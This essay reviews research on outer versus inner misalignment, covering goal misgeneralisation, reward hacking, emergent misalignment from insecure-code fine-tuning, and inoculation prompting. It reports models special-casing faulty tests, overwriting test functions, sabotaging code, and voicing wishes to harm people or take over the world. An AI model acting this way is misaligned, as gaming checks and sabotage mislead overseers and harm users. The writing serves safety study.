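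InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, is a less clear case. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had trained mostly on innocent questions, where informative answers were good, and had generalised to answering harmful questions informatively too. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training. If the raters would have preferred the advice on stealing, the model gave the kind of answer it was trained to give, so it did not misgeneralise.

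One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers, so their feedback was probably noisy. Shah and colleagues left the classification open. The model's answer alone was not enough to decide it, because the classification depended on how people had judged, or would have judged, other answers.

### What a rater would have decided

This difficulty underlies Rohin Shah's case against sorting failures as outer or inner. With human feedback, the investigator has to imagine someone judging the new situation and decide what conditions that person is under. In Shah's story of the farms, a captive programmer merges the useless print statements that a programmer free to refuse would reject.

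One commenter replied that people often do know what the reward would have been, because they can query the reward function, the reward model or the human raters. The hospital could show its doctors a child's record and ask for a label. This is a good answer when the new case resembles the old ones, as in Ngo's example in *Outer vs inner misalignment* of an agent that trained at the board game Go against an AI system and now plays a human.

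Asking the raters works less well when their answer depends on how someone asks. Suppose doctors see a resting pulse of 130 on a record without an age and answer "high need", then change their answer when they learn that the patient is a healthy baby. If the objective is the label doctors would give from the record alone, a model that selects the baby agrees with the objective, so the failure is outer. If the objective is their fully informed judgement, the failure is inner. The doctors can give both answers reliably, but this doesn't show which answer is the objective.

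The same commenter had a stronger objection to classifying failures in this way. A reward that nobody gave during training had no causal influence on the model, whether or not people know what that reward would have been. For example, Shimi classed the failures of his two maze designers differently, although their agents had received identical rewards. Shah accepted the objection as another reason to distrust the approach.

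The objection is right about what caused the failure. Anyone who accepts it has to classify the two agents' failures alike, either as inner failures under the feedback rule or as outer failures under Wentworth's original definition. Ngo complained that Wentworth's definition was this broad.

The reward in the new case still matters if training resumes. If the designers in Shimi's example add mazes with blue exits and other red objects, a reward for reaching the exit will correct the agent, while a reward for reaching red objects will reinforce its mistake. So designers should check which behaviour their reward function reinforces in the new mazes before they resume training, even though those rewards did not contribute to the original failure.

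Whether the target covers cases missing from training also matters for systems that continue to learn in use. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a world that never reset, where trees grew back more slowly when fewer were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that it always gained by chopping faster. Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. The agent could learn from the rewards for overcutting only after it had overcut. In a version where no tree could grow back once all were gone, that was too late to correct the mistake.

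### How many distinguishing cases training needs

The obvious response to a failure in new cases is to include such cases in training. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected it elsewhere. This approach worked less well in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed within a region in the upper right corner. Enlarging the region helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

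Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically how this can happen. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and let scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average score is within α of the best possible. Training normally finds only an approximately optimal agent. If it can end with any agent whose score is within ε of the best, it can end with this one whenever

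α ≤ ε

With 20 children among 1,000 patients, α is 0.02. A training run that stops within 0.03 of the lowest loss could therefore produce the model that is wrong about every child. The theorem shows only that this is possible. The probability depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the theorem does not model.

The researchers tested the idea in three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third. CoinRun's 2 per cent is therefore not a general threshold.

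Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training an agent on the levels where it has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between its score and the best possible score. An automated adversary looks for these levels and adds more of them to training. For example, if the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary presents more mazes with cheese elsewhere. Choosing levels only for low scores could waste training on mazes that no agent can solve, but those mazes produce no regret.

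In theory, this gives a guarantee. If the agent can see which level it is playing, some policy plays every level as well as possible and so has zero regret on each. An agent whose worst-case regret is at most ε then has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in use.

The available methods only approximate this. In the game with cheese usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The best method remained robust at every share above zero that the researchers tested, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is rarely available. In a game with keys and chests, a version that estimated the best score from the agent's own past attempts did worse than ordinary training. When training started with no distinguishing levels, the adversary could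 help only if it could create some.

The method also assumes that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. If the hospital adds 200 children but its doctors label them by adult standards, the model will learn the wrong rule from the new records. Under the feedback rule, the failure then changes from inner to outer, because wider coverage has replaced the doctors' hypothetical judgements with real ones, whose quality affects the model.

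### Cases that nobody thought to include

Designers can add children to the data because they know that children might become patients. But Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, usually in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant instead. Before 2020, few designers would have thought to include pandemic conditions in the training data.

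Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that training a model on some kinds of task can make it worse on others. They put the tag "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice questions, then trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions tagged A and refused those tagged B, while Bob did the reverse. After this stage, the model behaved like each character about half the time.

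The researchers next trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions tagged A, rewarding correct answers. Alice's answers earned rewards and Bob's refusals did not, so the model came to behave like Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions tagged A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those tagged B, although the questions were the same. In a version with six kinds of task, training on any three made the model refuse the other three. In another version, training on tasks marked 2025 left the model underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks.

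The researchers built these failures deliberately and say that natural ones may look quite different. Their results therefore show that broader training can fail to improve performance on the tasks it doesn't cover, but not how often this happens. The classification also depends on the training stage. The reward for correct answers was sound, so the refusals are an inner failure of the reinforcement learning. But the earlier examples had taught the model to refuse, so that earlier stage was an outer failure under the feedback rule.

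*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post from January 2026, suggests training more capable systems on more kinds of decisions and in more contexts. The new decisions could include whether to evade human control, or how to run the world if the opportunity arose. The post warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. One commenter added that the hard part is measuring whether the training worked, because developers who train on all the important decisions they can think of have none left to test how the system generalises.

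Some methods need no feedback on the new cases. The paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, reports that an agent generalised to the correct goal after it continued to learn, without any reward information, in levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent still needed access to the new levels, so this method helps only once developers know which cases are missing or the system has begun to encounter them.

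Shah and colleagues suggest another approach: keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a person whenever they disagree. The children's hospital could use ten models and send a child's record to a doctor unless all ten agreed. If the models disagreed about most children, doctors would have to assess most of them. If all ten shared a bias, which can happen when models differ only in their random seed, they would make the same mistake and no doctor would check it.

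## Language models whose misbehaviour does not match their labels

Wrong labels, spurious features and unfamiliar cases account for most of the failures so far, but some language models have misbehaved in ways that none of these explains well. What those models learned depended heavily on the instruction before an answer and the reasoning that led up to it.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

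Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to make a model cheat more by training it only on honest answers. Each programming problem they used came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For instance, the wrong test might give 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case. The researchers counted such programs as reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming and similar kinds of cheating.

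They prepared the training data in three steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, that told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It hacked in 28 per cent of its answers.
2. They drew ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones, which left 146 examples. A language model sorted the answers, and the researchers removed two or three hacks that it had missed.
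3. They deleted the system prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining questions and answers.

On new problems from the same source, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the system prompt in place while training on honest answers, the model hacked less often, as one would expect.

They also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. After training with the prompt deleted, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked at high rates, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the prompt in place.

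The most likely explanation is the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote before each program. This reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the 146 examples, included an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In the smallest-number problem, the reasoning included a possible workaround for the faulty test, but the program that followed was correct.

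The hospital could make the same mistake if it replaced its classifier with a language model that gives reasons. Suppose the staff tell the model to keep costs down. They then discard any selections that doctors don't approve and delete the instruction before training a new model on the remaining selections and reasons. Every remaining selection is right, but many of the reasons still discuss cost. The new model may learn to bring up cost without being asked, and sometimes to act on it.

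If "label" means the final program, bad labels can't explain the result, since every program was honest. A distribution shift can't explain it either. The training and test problems came from the same source, and the researchers also tested the model without the system prompt, which was absent in training too.

### Objections and a missing comparison

The filter may have missed some hacks. But the researchers checked many of the examples by hand, and they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model chose between an honest program and a hack.

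The filter could also have distorted the data by removing the problems that are easiest to hack. The remaining examples might then discuss hacking mainly because hacking was impractical there. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this risk, since even an easily hacked problem usually yields at least one honest answer.

Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through text that seems unrelated to the trait. This may have contributed, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers. But the results for other models suggest that it was not the whole cause.

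The post lacks the most useful comparison, a model trained on the programs without the reasoning. Several readers asked about this, and the researchers agreed that it would be informative. One of them predicted that halving the number of examples that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 per cent in other models, but these figures are guesses that the post does not test.

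Azarbal and her co-authors also claimed that training on hacks produced only slightly more hacking than training on honest answers with the prompt that asked for hacks deleted. A commenter called this misleading because the models trained on hacks had kept that prompt and could have learned to hack only on request. The researchers said that their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

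### Good programs, bad reasoning

Under the feedback rule, this failure could be inner or outer. If the feedback is the judgement on each program, all of it was good and the failure is inner. But the researchers also trained the model on the reasoning, which made it more likely to plan to pass faulty tests when the question had not asked it to. Anyone who wants feedback to reward right reasons as well as right outputs will call the failure outer.

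The objective passes Hubinger's test, because a model trained perfectly on unlimited honest answers would never hack, as none of those answers contains a hack. The failure is therefore an inner alignment problem in the broad sense. Under the narrow definition it is a robustness problem, though that is an odd name for a failure on problems just like those in training.

If we take the training environment to be the source of the training problems, Wentworth's definition gives the same result, because the best policy in that environment never hacks. If we take it to be only the 146 examples, the failure is outer, because a model could reproduce all of them and still hack everywhere else.

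Ngo's main-cause test can't give a result without more training runs. Restoring the system prompt prevented the increase in hacking, but this changes the model's input and not the feedback. If training on the programs without the reasoning also prevented the increase, the reasoning would be the main cause, and the failure would be outer for anyone who counts the reasoning as feedback.

Turner, a co-author, took the result as support for his view that reward shapes a network without specifying its goal. He argued that training had reinforced the model for considering special cases, even though it ended up avoiding them. A commenter distinguished the claim that training on a line of reasoning makes a model reason that way more often, which the experiment supports, from the claim that training strengthens the internal computations that produced the output. The second claim may not hold, because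 gradient descent tends to make whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same words, and that change could involve a different computation.

The experiment is only weak evidence for Turner's view, because it didn't test the second claim and used imitation instead of reward. But it is good evidence that "perfect labels" described the feedback too narrowly.

A later experiment by other researchers found a related effect with real rewards. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model hacked in 0.09 per cent of answers before training and in about 79 per cent afterwards. When a perfectly accurate monitor was used to exclude every hack from the training updates, the final rate was 0.9 per cent and had been rising slowly. Correct programs that also overwrote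 the test function had not been excluded, and the overwriting became more common. Penalising hacks instead of excluding them kept the rate at about zero.

### Insecure code and the teacher's request

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on answers containing code with security holes. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world in answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

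In one control, training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning alone was not responsible. In another, the training data contained insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. This did not produce the effect either, so insecure code was not enough by itself.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions picked for interesting behaviour, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

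Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. For one model, the secure-code copy wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described threatening the person with a gun. Another language model scored the completions, and the researchers counted a model as emergently misaligned when its insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than its secure-code copy.

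GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. Three others showed it with one seed. The effect came late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 steps, before its other answers got significantly worse. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the researchers could stop training early enough to avoid it and keep at least 90 per cent of the skill.

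Every model was trained on the same insecure code, so the code can't explain these differences. Earlier training, size and inductive bias must matter too. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites evidence that models learn a broad change of character more easily than a change confined to one subject. It also cites an argument that such narrow data don't realistically represent full training, in which developers would mix in ordinary examples.

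Some of the apparent misalignment may be a loss of ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that their susceptibility ranged across almost the entire scale used to measure it. All eight also gave coherent answers less often after fine-tuning. An incoherent answer is poor evidence that a model has acquired a bad goal, even if a judge finds the answer alarming.

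### Judging an answer together with its request

The feedback rule distinguishes the two kinds of insecure data well if the investigator judges each answer together with its request. Code with a hidden security hole is a bad answer for someone who wants working software, but a good one for a teacher who asked for an example. Only the first data set therefore contains bad feedback, which makes the broad misbehaviour an outer failure. The rule doesn't explain why bad feedback about code should change answers about betrayal, on which the model received no feedback.

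Replacing the insecure code with secure code prevented the broad misbehaviour, so Ngo's test also points to an outer failure, at least if we count sources instead of individual labels.

Under Wentworth's definition, outer alignment fails for both data sets, although only one of them led to clear misbehaviour. A malicious model and a model that is merely willing to write insecure code could both fit either set perfectly.

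Applying Hubinger's test requires imagining the missing labels. If the imagined answers to questions outside programming all come from helpful people, an optimal model misbehaves only when it writes code. If they come from a malicious author, it misbehaves everywhere. The objective fails in both cases because the model still writes insecure code, but the broad misbehaviour comes from the objective only in the second case.

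Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reported a harder case for the feedback rule in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. If the developers wanted a model with odd tastes, all the feedback was good and the failure is an inner alignment problem.

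This result supports Turner's view better than the insecure code does. A critic of Turner can say that the insecure code was bad feedback for the requests it answered, but an odd taste in music isn't a bad answer to a question about musical taste. Judging the feedback more carefully would not have revealed the problem, but the result makes sense if training changes a model in ways the answers don't specify.

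### Changing the instruction and keeping the reward

Training with rewards can make misbehaviour spread to other tasks, just as training on written examples can. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had taught a model about ways of cheating, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by trying to sabotage code. Penalising the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also prevented it, even though the model kept cheating and being rewarded for it.

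The cheating is an outer failure under all four rules, because the tests gave high rewards to programs that the developers didn't want. The sabotage is harder to classify:

- Under the feedback rule, it is outer if the investigator looks for any bad feedback, since the cheating earned rewards, but inner if only feedback on sabotage counts.
- Under Hubinger's test, it is inner in the broad sense if the reward function would have scored sabotage low.
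- Under Wentworth's definition, it is outer, because a model that only cheats and a model that also commits sabotage elsewhere can earn the same rewards in training.
- Under Ngo's test, it is outer, because penalising the cheating was enough to prevent it.

Ngo's test covers only changes to the rewards, so someone using it would not have found the other repair, which was to change the instruction. That repair changed the spread of the misbehaviour even though the reward and the rewarded behaviour stayed the same. This is stronger evidence for Turner's view than the experiment with honest programs. A defender of the feedback rule can reply that cheating is a good response to an instruction that permits it, so the new instruction turned bad feedback into good feedback.

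### How inoculation prompting works

Tan and colleagues call this method inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when people use the model. In their simplest example, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers in capitalised Spanish and tested it with a short, neutral prompt. When the training prompt told the model to answer in Spanish, 75 per cent of its test answers were in capitalised English. When the training prompt asked for capitals, 96 per cent were in ordinary Spanish.

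They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, with a system prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. When they tested the model without that prompt, broad misalignment almost disappeared in all three cases, but the narrow habits remained. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the bad behaviour gave no protection, so changing the prompt between training and testing was not enough on its own.

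The researchers' explanation is that a model learns less from text it already expects. Suppose, treating a whole answer as one choice, that a model would give a certain insecure answer with probability 0.05 after an ordinary request, and 0.6 after the prompt about malice. The usual loss for an answer with probability p, and the size of the push towards that answer, are

loss = −ln p

push = 1 − p

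With these invented figures, the prompt lowers the loss from 3.0 to 0.51 and the push from 0.95 to 0.40, so training puts much less pressure on the model to become insecure in general.

For this to work, the model must already connect the instruction with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to speak German when its prompt named it Alice and Spanish when its prompt named it Bob. They then trained it on more German answers under the name Alice, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob too. The hospital's original classifier couldn't benefit from such a prompt. If the staff added a column reading "billing office" to all 1,000 records, the column would never vary in training, so the classifier couldn't learn to connect it with the spending labels.

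Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on several kinds of faulty data. When they trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on programs that worked only for the visible test, adding a request for such programs to the training prompts made the model hack less in ordinary use and solve more problems correctly. They also trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews were favourable exactly when they mentioned ambience. Instructing the model during training to rate reviews that mentioned ambience more highly recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Similarly, the hospital could tell a language model during training to select everyone with the scanner mark, then drop the instruction.

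The prompts that best brought out a behaviour before training generally protected best against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four experiments. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation. But some prompts protected Qwen-2-7B well even though none had made it hack before training.

Small changes in wording also mattered. A model trained on a mathematics task where the user was always right learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this much more than telling it to "respond as if" it was correct. The feedback was good in both versions, so neither the feedback rule nor a fuller description of the feedback would have predicted the difference. Turner's view allows for such differences but did not predict this one either.

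These results also help explain the experiment with honest programs, in which the researchers did the reverse of inoculation by deleting a prompt that accounted for the talk of cheating. Tan and colleagues note that Azarbal and others later used inoculation to reduce specification gaming in reinforcement learning. Inoculation was less successful in the Qwen3-4B experiment, where it gave modest protection against hacking, with some loss of programming performance and large differences between runs.

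Wentworth's definition doesn't capture the improvement from inoculation. If the training data shows hacks in response to ordinary requests, every optimal model hacks. If it shows hacks only in response to requests for them, a model that always hacks is still optimal, but so is one that hacks only on request. Wentworth calls both cases outer failures because one bad optimum is enough. Shimi required only that some optimal policies be aligned, and so would count the objective as successful in the second case. The learner's inductive bias would then determine which of the two models training produces.

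### Misbehaviour that returns under another prompt

Inoculated models still learn some of the unwanted behaviour. After Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code, a prompt that called the model evil brought the broad misalignment back. A prompt that told it to write secure code also brought some of the misalignment back.

The teaching control has the same weakness. The stated purpose limited the spread of misalignment but did not completely prevent it. Models trained on insecure code for teaching behaved well under the default prompt, but gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the prompt mentioned a class on cybersecurity. The original model showed no misalignment under that prompt, so the new training must have contributed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also cites a study of open models in which the teaching version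 was significantly more misaligned than the original model.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured such a return of misbehaviour after using an invented word to mark the unsafe training examples. On test questions like those in training, misalignment was 0.21 under the default prompt, 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. On less familiar questions, it rose from 0.17 to between 0.27 and 0.37. Prompts that negated the training instruction often brought out the misbehaviour too.

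Wording alone is a poor guide to which prompts will revive the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to do so if it produced an internal state close to the one the training prompt produced. Similarity of internal states was a better predictor than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is a correlation from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, so it doesn't show that the internal state causes the behaviour to return.

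If an instruction to write secure code triggers malicious behaviour, the failure is inner under the feedback rule, because all the inoculated examples were good responses to their own instructions. Developers could miss this failure if they test a model only under its default prompt. They also need to try prompts that resemble the training instructions, including harmless ones.
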